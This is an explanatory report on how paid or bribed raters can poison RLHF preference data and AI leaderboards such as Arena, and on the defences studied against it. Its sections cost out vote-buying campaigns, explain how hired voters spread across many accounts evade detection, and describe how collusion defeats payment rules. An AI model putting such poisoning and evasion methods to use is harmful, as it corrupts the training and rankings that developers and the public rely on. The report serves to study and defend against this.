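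Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model. An honest person's votes on unrelated models should help a given model about as often as they hurt it. If each vote were like a coin toss, 20 votes would all help a particular model about one time in a million. A site that checked all 427 models would still find such a run for roughly one honest voter in 2,500. The site would also have to recognise returning voters, probably through logins. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation would remain hard to detect if a group shared the work or each person manipulated only some of their votes.

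Even a few votes that detection misses can matter. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can change the top of a ranking.

### Test questions for paid workers

Test questions that catch careless workers, often called golden questions, are harder to write for preference data than for image labels such as "cat" or "dog", because honest people may prefer different answers.

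In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good test question has a clear answer and looks like the ordinary work. They find candidates by selecting the pairs where a reward model is most confident. In most of the six human preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label in more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They suggest that human experts then check the selection.

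An experiment with 90 paid annotators compared realistic check questions with a common survey check that tells people which option to choose. Annotators who passed a check outperformed those who made a mistake on it by a wider margin in the rest of the work when the check was a realistic question. Instructions such as "Please select the first option" are easy to recognise, so a careless worker can obey them and skim everything else.

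Workers may also adjust their effort to the test. If a worker's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether they pass would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that when workers do just enough to earn a bonus, it shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(*n* log *n*)

where *n* is the number of test questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 would therefore reduce the uncertainty by only a little more than half.

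Test questions catch bribed raters less easily than careless ones. The questions need clear answers, so someone paid to favour a brand can answer them all correctly and favour it only on close calls. Those may be the labels that matter most, since Wu found that reversing labels on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal. Test questions can also fail honest raters if a reward model selects them. If the model has already learned a bias from earlier raters, its confident answers may share that bias, and honest raters who disagree will fail the test.

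### Agreement can favour the wrong people

When several people label the same pair, a vendor can look for raters who often disagree with the others. Honest raters disagree quite often, though. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), two annotators chose the same winner 72.1% of the time, when chance alone would give about 50%. Statisticians often correct for chance with a measure called kappa:

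kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.421. Kappa can be misleading when one answer is rare. On one yes-or-no question, annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time, and kappa was 0.411 even though the published figures imply that about 88% of the answers matched. A vendor that used a fixed kappa cut-off could reject good work.

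Removing raters who disagree can erase a sincere minority, as can a bonus for agreement. If raters split 70 to 30, a filter that keeps only those who agree with more than half of the others will keep only the majority.

Bought labels can make this worse. If 30% of raters are paid to choose answer A and the rest are evenly divided, A gets 65% of the labels. The paid raters are then in the majority, and the filter removes honest raters who prefer B.

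Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets that included known spammers (people who had failed quality checks). The datasets were DICES, the collection of safety judgments mentioned earlier, with 19 spammers among 123 annotators, and a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The filters often removed honest people who disagreed instead of spammers. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, and removing more made the average label less accurate. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone.

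Most spammers looked like other raters. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the filters worked best on people who answered at random. A rater who always gives the most common answer can even score well on agreement. This makes paid praise harder to detect, since raters paid to favour one side are also likely to be predictable.

Companies differ in how much they trust agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement in a 2022 project, unlike Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. The Anthropic researchers banned only a few people whose data were very poor.

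Asking people the same question twice can help distinguish raters with a minority opinion from careless ones. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that lasting differences of opinion can be measured by taking how often two different people disagree and subtracting how often one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B, two random people disagree 42% of the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone instead answers at random, with a 70% chance of choosing A, both rates are 42%. A rater who always follows a sponsor's instructions would also appear to have a lasting difference of opinion, so this method has the same weakness as Ghafouri and colleagues' proposed consistency checks.

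### Estimating each rater's reliability

A more sophisticated approach gives reliable raters more influence. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate both the correct answers and each rater's error rates when neither is known. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied it to preference labels. The calculation works roughly as follows:

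1. Start with a guess at the correct label for each comparison, such as the majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they choose A, B or a tie when the correct label is A, B or a tie. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible correct label.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. If there are no ties and A and B are equally likely beforehand, the weight for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A therefore has an 80% probability of being correct, even though most raters chose B.

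The method can fail badly when most raters share a bias. If three of five raters always choose the longer answer, the calculation may treat the longer answer as correct and score those three as perfectly reliable. The other two, who judge on quality and choose the longer answer half the time, would get a reliability of 50%, which gives their labels no weight when there are only two answers to choose from.

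A confusion matrix can also hide favouritism. It can show that a rater chooses the first answer too often. But if the site randomises the order, a rater who favours one brand will make errors in both directions and may just look unreliable. An analyst would have to relabel the choices by brand to see the pattern, which requires knowing to look for brand favouritism.

Huang, Zong and colleagues used the reliability scores to choose training labels and to give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. This often improved the trained models, though not on every test. With DPO on the MultiPref dataset, one model's score on a difficult benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while another's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The experiment didn't test whether the method could find bought labels.

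The scores were also unreliable for annotators who had labelled few pairs. Most of the lowest-scoring annotators among MultiPref's 227 had labelled very few, so a vendor that excluded them could lose good new workers. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, did not identify its raters, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a substitute for rater identity.

*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a related method that allows different groups to have different correct answers. It can keep a minority's view from being treated as error, but only if enough people from that group judge each item. As the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%, the method's accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22%.

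### Tracing a reward model's errors to individual labels

Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how a reward model's errors on a set of trusted examples would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels that would increase the errors are suspicious, whoever gave them. Unlike agreement statistics, this method could reveal a bias that most raters share, as long as the trusted examples are free of it.

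Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another. Given one reversed and one unaltered label, the method ranked the reversed one as more suspicious 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other statistical methods did so about 60% of the time.

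They also used the method on the original labels, looking for a bias towards long answers. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct and 15 to be ties, so deleting everything the method flagged would have removed many good labels. The method is more useful for deciding which labels a person should check first.

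The trusted examples have to match the problem. To find a bias towards length, the researchers used examples in which the better answer was also short. As few as 50 were enough, but when the examples came from a different dataset, the ranking score fell from 80% to 62%. A company looking for paid praise of a shoe brand would first have to suspect that brand, and would then need trusted comparisons involving it. Even then, a high influence score wouldn't show whether the rater had been bribed or just liked the shoes.

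### Hired people can cast votes that look legitimate

Detection is hardest when a rich opponent hires many real people, which Huang and colleagues concede could happen. In the earlier estimate, moving a model from second place to first took 580 bought votes, spread over 124,000 comparisons. If 1,000 people shared that work, each would meet the target model only 0.58 times on average. Most would cast one bought vote or none and could vote honestly the rest of the time, so no test of one person's votes could reliably identify them.

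If the site could combine the group's votes, it would see that the target had won all 580 of its comparisons, when a model with a 70% win rate should win about 406. But the site would first have to know which 1,000 accounts belonged together, and people using their own devices and writing their own prompts might leave nothing to link their accounts. As with Amazon's review buyers, the proof might have to come from outside the voting data, such as from payment records or the messages used to recruit voters.

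Detection can still force a campaign to use more accounts. Huang and colleagues measure a detector by how many malicious votes an account can cast before the site flags it. If that number were 50 and the attackers voted in every comparison to avoid suspicion, they would need 2,480 accounts instead of one to vote in 124,000 comparisons.

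## How can feedback be collected and combined so that bought praise counts for less?

Detection can fail when a campaign hires many people to cast a few votes each. A site can still make those votes more expensive to buy, limit their influence, and keep records that help find them later. Researchers have tested few of these defences against bribed raters, and most exist only as calculations, proofs or proposals.

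### What a campaign costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues give a formula for the cost of manipulating a leaderboard in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

total cost = (*N* / *m*, rounded up) × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of identification

*N* is the number of actions (votes or comparisons viewed), and *m* is the number of actions one account can take before the site blocks it. The cost of identification is the one-time expense of training software to recognise the target model's answers.

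If Arena had no defences, an attacker would need only one account and actions would cost almost nothing, so the only real expense would be identifying which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues put that expense at no more than $440, for 200 prompts at about $2.20 each. They assumed that the attacker would collect 50 answers to each prompt from 30 models. Arena has always had some defences, so a real campaign would have cost more.

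To see what logins and rate limits add, take the earlier estimate that moving a model from second place to first would mean viewing about 124,000 comparisons. The researchers don't give a price per account, so suppose each one costs $5.

| Defence | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
| Login, with 100 comparisons per account | 1,240 | $6,640 |
| Login, with 10 comparisons per account | 12,400 | $62,440 |
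| Login, with 100 comparisons per account and a new prompt each time | 1,240 | About $279,000 |

A few thousand dollars might not deter a company that wants the publicity of first place, so the limit has to be strict. Huang and colleagues suggest basing it on ordinary visitors' usage, for example by setting it at the median. In their Arena data, 477,322 users cast about 1.67 million votes, or 3.5 each on average. A limit of ten would therefore not affect most users, but it would restrict enthusiasts who cast many honest votes. Tests for suspicious voting, such as the likelihood test, also lower *m* if they block an account before it reaches the limit.

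Requiring new prompts adds the most to the attacker's cost in this example because the attacker would have to train new identification software for each one. But the $2.20 estimate depends on that method. Fleisig and colleagues identify openly available models by calculating the probability each model assigns to an answer, which works on any prompt without further training. A developer promoting its own model could also recognize its output by checking its records or by hiding a watermark in the answers. For these attackers, new prompts would add much less than $273,000.

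The formula also shows who can avoid the cost of accounts. Employees and fans already have their own, and may vote for nothing.

Fleisig and colleagues also recommend stopping visitors from viewing many comparisons without voting. This is meant to deter people who wait for one model and skip everything else. But Min and colleagues found in simulations that votes between two other models can also raise the target model's ranking, so a dishonest visitor who has to vote every time can still use those votes to promote it.

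Requiring logins may also change the ranking even if nobody cheats. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use Arena differently once they are no longer anonymous, and some may leave. Suppose half of visitors would accept a login and prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, while the other half would leave and prefer A only 45% of the time. The models are tied before the login requirement, but afterwards A leads by 35 Elo points, compared with 17 from buying 5% of the votes in the earlier example. A site could measure this effect by first requiring logins from a random half of its visitors.

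### Paying for honesty without knowing the right answer

Vendors and platforms also control how lying affects a rater's pay. If pay depends on a favourable verdict, honest raters who dislike the answer lose money. Flat pay removes that penalty but gives raters no financial reason to be careful. A bonus for agreeing with other raters encourages people with minority opinions to hide them.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to reward honesty when nobody can check the answer. They compare each person's report with other people's reports, but in a way that should make the truth pay best. The best-known example is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer then scores

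ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if it isn't the most common.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose people who prefer answer A predict that 40% of raters will choose it, while people who prefer B predict only 20%. If each rater trusts their own prediction and knows how the other side thinks, they will expect these scores:

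| Rater's real preference | Expected score for choosing A | Expected score for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| B | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Both kinds of rater expect to do better by telling the truth, even the rater who prefers A and expects to be in the minority. A bonus for agreement would have encouraged that rater to choose B.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method on people who had a reason to lie. In one experiment, 133 participants said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of them. Some participants were told that those with truth-serum scores in the top third would each win $25. For the others, chance decided who won. Some people in each group also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

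The 10-cent payment made people in the control group claim more items, both real and invented. People paid by truth-serum score claimed fewer invented items than the control group, with or without the 10 cents, and about as many real ones. They also spent longer on the survey, averaging 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds. Weaver and Prelec had told this group that honesty would raise their scores, so the explanation may account for some of the difference. But in another experiment, people paid by score without any explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

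Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a bribe from outside, but the bribe was small. Claiming to recognise all 24 invented items would have earned a participant $2.40, while the prize was $25. Participants also reported which items they recognised, not which of two AI answers they preferred.

### Payment rules designed for comparisons

The truth serum requires a prediction from every rater on every question. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a rule that needs only the comparisons. Suppose Maya compares answers A and B, Noor compares C and B, and Omar compares C and A. Maya prefers A, which suggests to her that A is good and B is weak, so she expects Noor to choose C over B and Omar to choose A over C.

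Count a verdict as +1 if the rater chooses the first answer in the pair and −1 if they choose the second. Maya's payment is

(Maya × Noor) − (Maya × Omar)

If she thinks Noor has a 60% chance of choosing C and Omar has a 40% chance, an honest verdict earns her 0.4 on average and a false one loses her 0.4. If all three lazily choose the first answer, they earn nothing, whereas a simple bonus for agreement would pay them in full.

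Chen and colleagues calculated what the rule would have paid 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody was actually paid under the rule, so the calculation doesn't show that it would make people more honest. The researchers had also chosen a fairly similar group of people, and they warn that the rule may fail when preferences are polarised, because raters then can't use their own opinion to predict other people's.

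A newer rule, from *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), applies to rankings of several answers. A rater gains one point for each pair of answers that a second rater puts in the same order and loses one point for each pair in the opposite order. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores +1.

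This is a bonus for agreement, which, in the earlier example, encouraged a rater with a minority opinion to lie. The researchers avoid that problem by assuming that a rater who prefers A to B always thinks another rater is more likely than not to agree. Under that assumption, a rater who answers honestly is at least as likely to reach any given payment as one who lies. This matters to workers who need a minimum score to be rehired and so care about more than their average pay. The assumption is reasonable when some answers are simply better, but it fails for a rater who prefers short answers and knows that most people like longer ones.

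All three methods need several people to judge the same or overlapping sets of answers. A data vendor can arrange that at extra cost, but Arena can't easily, because visitors write their own prompts and two people rarely see the same answers.

### Outside money and collusion defeat these rules

Under these rules, raters expect to earn less by lying, but a sponsor can make up the difference. In the truth-serum example, a rater who prefers B expects to lose about 0.2 points by choosing A. A sponsor would therefore have to offer just over 20 cents per label if the vendor pays $1 per point, but only just over 2 cents if the vendor pays 10 cents per point. *Carrot and Stick* does not model outside incentives, such as those of people who deliberately distort a ranking.

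Collusion does more damage because it can make the vendor reward dishonest ratings. Suppose sponsors secretly pay 30% of raters to choose A, and the other raters are evenly split. A then gets 65% of the labels. If everyone predicted 50%, A is surprisingly common and scores +0.26, while B scores −0.36. The vendor would pay a bonus to the bribed raters and penalise honest raters who preferred B.

The rule for three raters can fail in the same way. Suppose Omar always chooses A because a sponsor pays him, and Maya knows this. Maya prefers B and expects Noor to choose C over B only 40% of the time, but she now earns an average of 0.8 by choosing A and loses an average of 0.8 by choosing B.

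The guarantee for rankings also covers only the case where one person lies and everyone else is honest. If all raters submit the same fixed ranking, they can earn at least as much as honest raters. Chen and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle and rephrase the answers shown to each rater, so that an agreement such as "always put the first answer on top" no longer works. This wouldn't stop raters who agreed to favour whichever answer recommends a particular shoe.

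### Training methods that leave little to gain from lying

Some raters may lie to influence the model, even if nobody pays them to. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether training can remove that motive. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

The paper gives an example of how misreporting can work. To make it concrete, suppose one labeller cares only about friendliness and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on friendliness and zero on accuracy. If both labellers are honest, their combined scores are 1.0 for A and 0.75 for B, so the model learns to give A. The first labeller then pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like friendliness. A's total falls to 0.5, B's stays at 0.75, and the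 model learns to give B instead. The first labeller gains 0.25 by lying, and the second loses 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

However, full protection can make the model much worse. With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best possible model, so a group of ten could end up with a tenth of the satisfaction it might have had. The proof uses a classic result about elections, which implies that a fully strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Although this loss is a worst case, it means that no method can guarantee both complete honesty and a good model in every situation.

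The researchers therefore propose a compromise, the pessimistic median:

1. Fit a separate set of preferences for each labeller, with one weight for each feature of an answer, such as friendliness.
2. Work out how uncertain each of those estimates is.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that the uncertainty allows.

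The median limits how far one person can move the result. Suppose five labellers have weights of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for mentioning a brand. If the last one is bribed and reports 10, the mean rises from 0.1 to 2.06 but the median stays at 0.1. If three of the five are bribed to report 10, the median also rises to 10.

Labellers still have a small incentive to lie because the estimates are uncertain. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels per person, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Adding labellers makes the median a better approximation of the average, but it also increases another error, which is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of labellers. Going from 10 labellers to 40 would require 16 times as many labels from each person to keep that error constant.

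These proofs rest on strong assumptions. Preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, the training process must be able to adjust each feature independently, and everyone must label a wide enough variety of answers. Modern reward models don't satisfy the first assumption, and many people who rate chatbots leave only a few ratings.

Strategyproofness is also not designed to prevent bribery. Suppose a sponsor pays a labeller according to how often the finished model recommends its shoe. The labeller now wants the model to recommend the shoe, and a strategyproof method would encourage them to report that preference accurately. Using the median would limit the payment's effect, but only while most labellers were independent of the sponsor.

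*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes giving more influence to workers whose past feedback was more accurate, and proves that workers then do best by being truthful. The total shortfall compared with an ideal method grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round falls towards zero. But if the platform's measure of accuracy favours a brand, bribed workers will gain influence.

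*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that a platform has to choose its incentives together with how it samples raters and combines their judgments. The bribery examples support this, since a payment rule that works for independent raters can reward raters who collude.

### Limiting the weight of any one source

A simpler defence is to cap how many judgments from each account enter the data. In one of Hillel and colleagues' experiments, a simulated user supplied 200 of 2,000 training items. A cap of ten per account would have cut that user's share to about 0.6%. The attacker could get round the cap with 20 accounts, so how well it works depends on how much an account costs. The cap also wouldn't stop someone from buying one vote each from 200 people.

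Other defences change how a leaderboard turns votes into scores. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of Bradley-Terry that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The weight of a win by the model in place *r* is

(1 − β) + β/*r*

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. At their preferred value of 0.75, a win by the top model counts fully and a win by the tenth-placed model counts as 0.325.

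The researchers tested the method against developers who add copies of other models to improve their own model's rank. The largest gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average best gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Stronger weighting raised the average further, to 4.39 at a β of 1. They did not test the method against bought votes. It would offer little protection at the top of the leaderboard, because a bought win for the leading model would keep its full weight.

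They also suggest grouping prompts by type and giving each group equal weight, so that nobody can raise a model's ranking by flooding the site with prompts it handles well. But bought votes would then count for more in small groups. If English has 9,000 votes and Hungarian has 1,000, equal weighting makes each Hungarian vote count nine times as much as an English one.

Their kernel-smoothed version of Bradley-Terry is only a proposal. It is meant to reduce the benefit of many similar votes. It replaces each model's strength with a sum over all the prompts and answers in the data, in which similar ones count more:

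smoothed score of an answer = sum of (strength of the model that wrote each answer × similarity to that answer)

The probability that A wins is then A's smoothed score divided by the sum of both smoothed scores. Suppose model A is four times as strong as model B, their answers have a similarity of 0.5, and nothing else in the data resembles them. A's smoothed score is 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and B's is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. A's chance of winning is 60%, compared with 80% under the ordinary formula.

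Fleisig and colleagues expect repeated votes to have diminishing returns under this method, but in this simple case they don't. If someone adds 100 copies of the same comparison, both smoothed scores grow by the same factor, which cancels out, and each copy still adds equally to the evidence for A. Any benefit would have to come from how the copies affect other similar comparisons. Measuring the similarity of every pair of answers could also take a lot of computation.

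### Why labels alone can't reveal a bought lead

Developers can also change how the model learns from labels. Some training losses allow for a known share of flipped labels, but they usually assume that errors are equally likely in either direction. This correction made the estimate worse in the earlier example of bought votes. In tests by Fu and colleagues, one such loss barely reduced the damage from deliberate contamination.

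In that example, two equal models had a recorded win rate of 0.525. An analyst who knew that 5% of votes had been bought, and for which side, could reverse the effect exactly:

(0.525 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.5

But if nobody had bought votes, the same correction would erase a real lead. The labels aren't enough to tell which case applies, because a model that wins 52.5% of honest votes has the same record as a model that is only as good as its rival but had 5% of the votes bought for it.

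Some researchers do not assume that errors are random. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, one group assumes that someone may manipulate a limited share of both the answers and the labels, while two others consider only flipped labels. Such an approach covers one-sided flips if they stay below the limit. These methods can reduce the damage, but no method can distinguish those two cases using only the labels.

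| Method | Main assumption | Does it handle bought votes that favour one side? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per account | Extra accounts are expensive | Only from one person or a small group | Proposal |
| Pessimistic median | Most labellers are honest and label enough answers | Partly, if fewer than half are bribed | Proof |
| Weighting by past accuracy | The platform can measure accuracy fairly | Only if the measure doesn't share the bias | Proof |
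| Less weight for wins by low-ranked models | Those wins matter less | Unknown | Simulated against added models |
| Kernel smoothing | Dishonest votes involve similar prompts and answers | Unknown | Proposal |
| Loss for random flips | Errors are equally likely in both directions | No | Tested, with little benefit |

Of these methods, only the loss for random flips is designed for random noise. The median and weighting by accuracy should also reduce the effect of careless raters. The other three have little effect on random errors spread across many people.

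### Recording how each judgment was obtained

A developer can't tell from a label why someone gave it, so they need to record the reason separately. Liu and colleagues argue that an audit must examine who judged what, as well as how much each person contributed. Assigning some raters by a public rule reduced steering in their tests. The more detailed records described below are proposals, and their effect on bought praise is untested.

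A useful record for each judgment would include:

- what prompted the request, such as a pop-up after a user typed "thanks"
- who could have received the same request but didn't
- the amount of any reward, who paid it and on what condition
- a code that links judgments by the same person without revealing their name
- the instructions the rater saw and the rule that assigned the task

A company that records which users it didn't ask can correct for selective requests. In the earlier chatbot example, the company asked only 500 of its 1,000 users, and 450 of those 500 were satisfied. Suppose it also asks a random 50 of the other 500, and 15 of them are satisfied. Each of these 50 represents ten users, so the corrected figure is (450 + 150) / 1,000, or 60%, which is the true rate. This works if everyone asked responds. If the company had asked none of the other 500, no weighting could have recovered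 the true rate.

A developer that records which judgments were rewarded can treat them differently. It could keep a paid rater's written reasons but leave out the vote, much as one proposal for Amazon keeps the text of incentivized reviews but drops their stars. If it later discovers a bribe, it can remove the affected labels and retrain the model. Linking judgments by the same person carries a risk. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the collector used such histories to steer the results. The developer could reduce that risk by giving the histories to its auditors but not to the people who assign tasks.

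A developer could also keep some organic feedback out of training. If a model wins 52.5% of its rewarded comparisons against a rival but only 50% of its organic ones, the reward may be responsible. Detecting a gap that small would take about 3,200 votes of each kind on the same pair of models, even at a fairly lenient threshold of two standard errors. The developer could also check whether a reward model's scores predict organic choices as accurately as rewarded ones.

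A gap between volunteered and rewarded feedback wouldn't prove bribery, because the people who give each kind may have different tastes. Randomly varying the reward among otherwise similar raters would be a fairer test. The lack of a gap wouldn't prove that the data are clean, either. If a developer secretly pays Arena visitors, Arena will record their votes as organic, and the bought praise will be in the set meant to reveal it. A small panel of known people, with comparisons assigned at random, would be harder to infiltrate, though its judgments would be solicited and its members' tastes might not match the public's.
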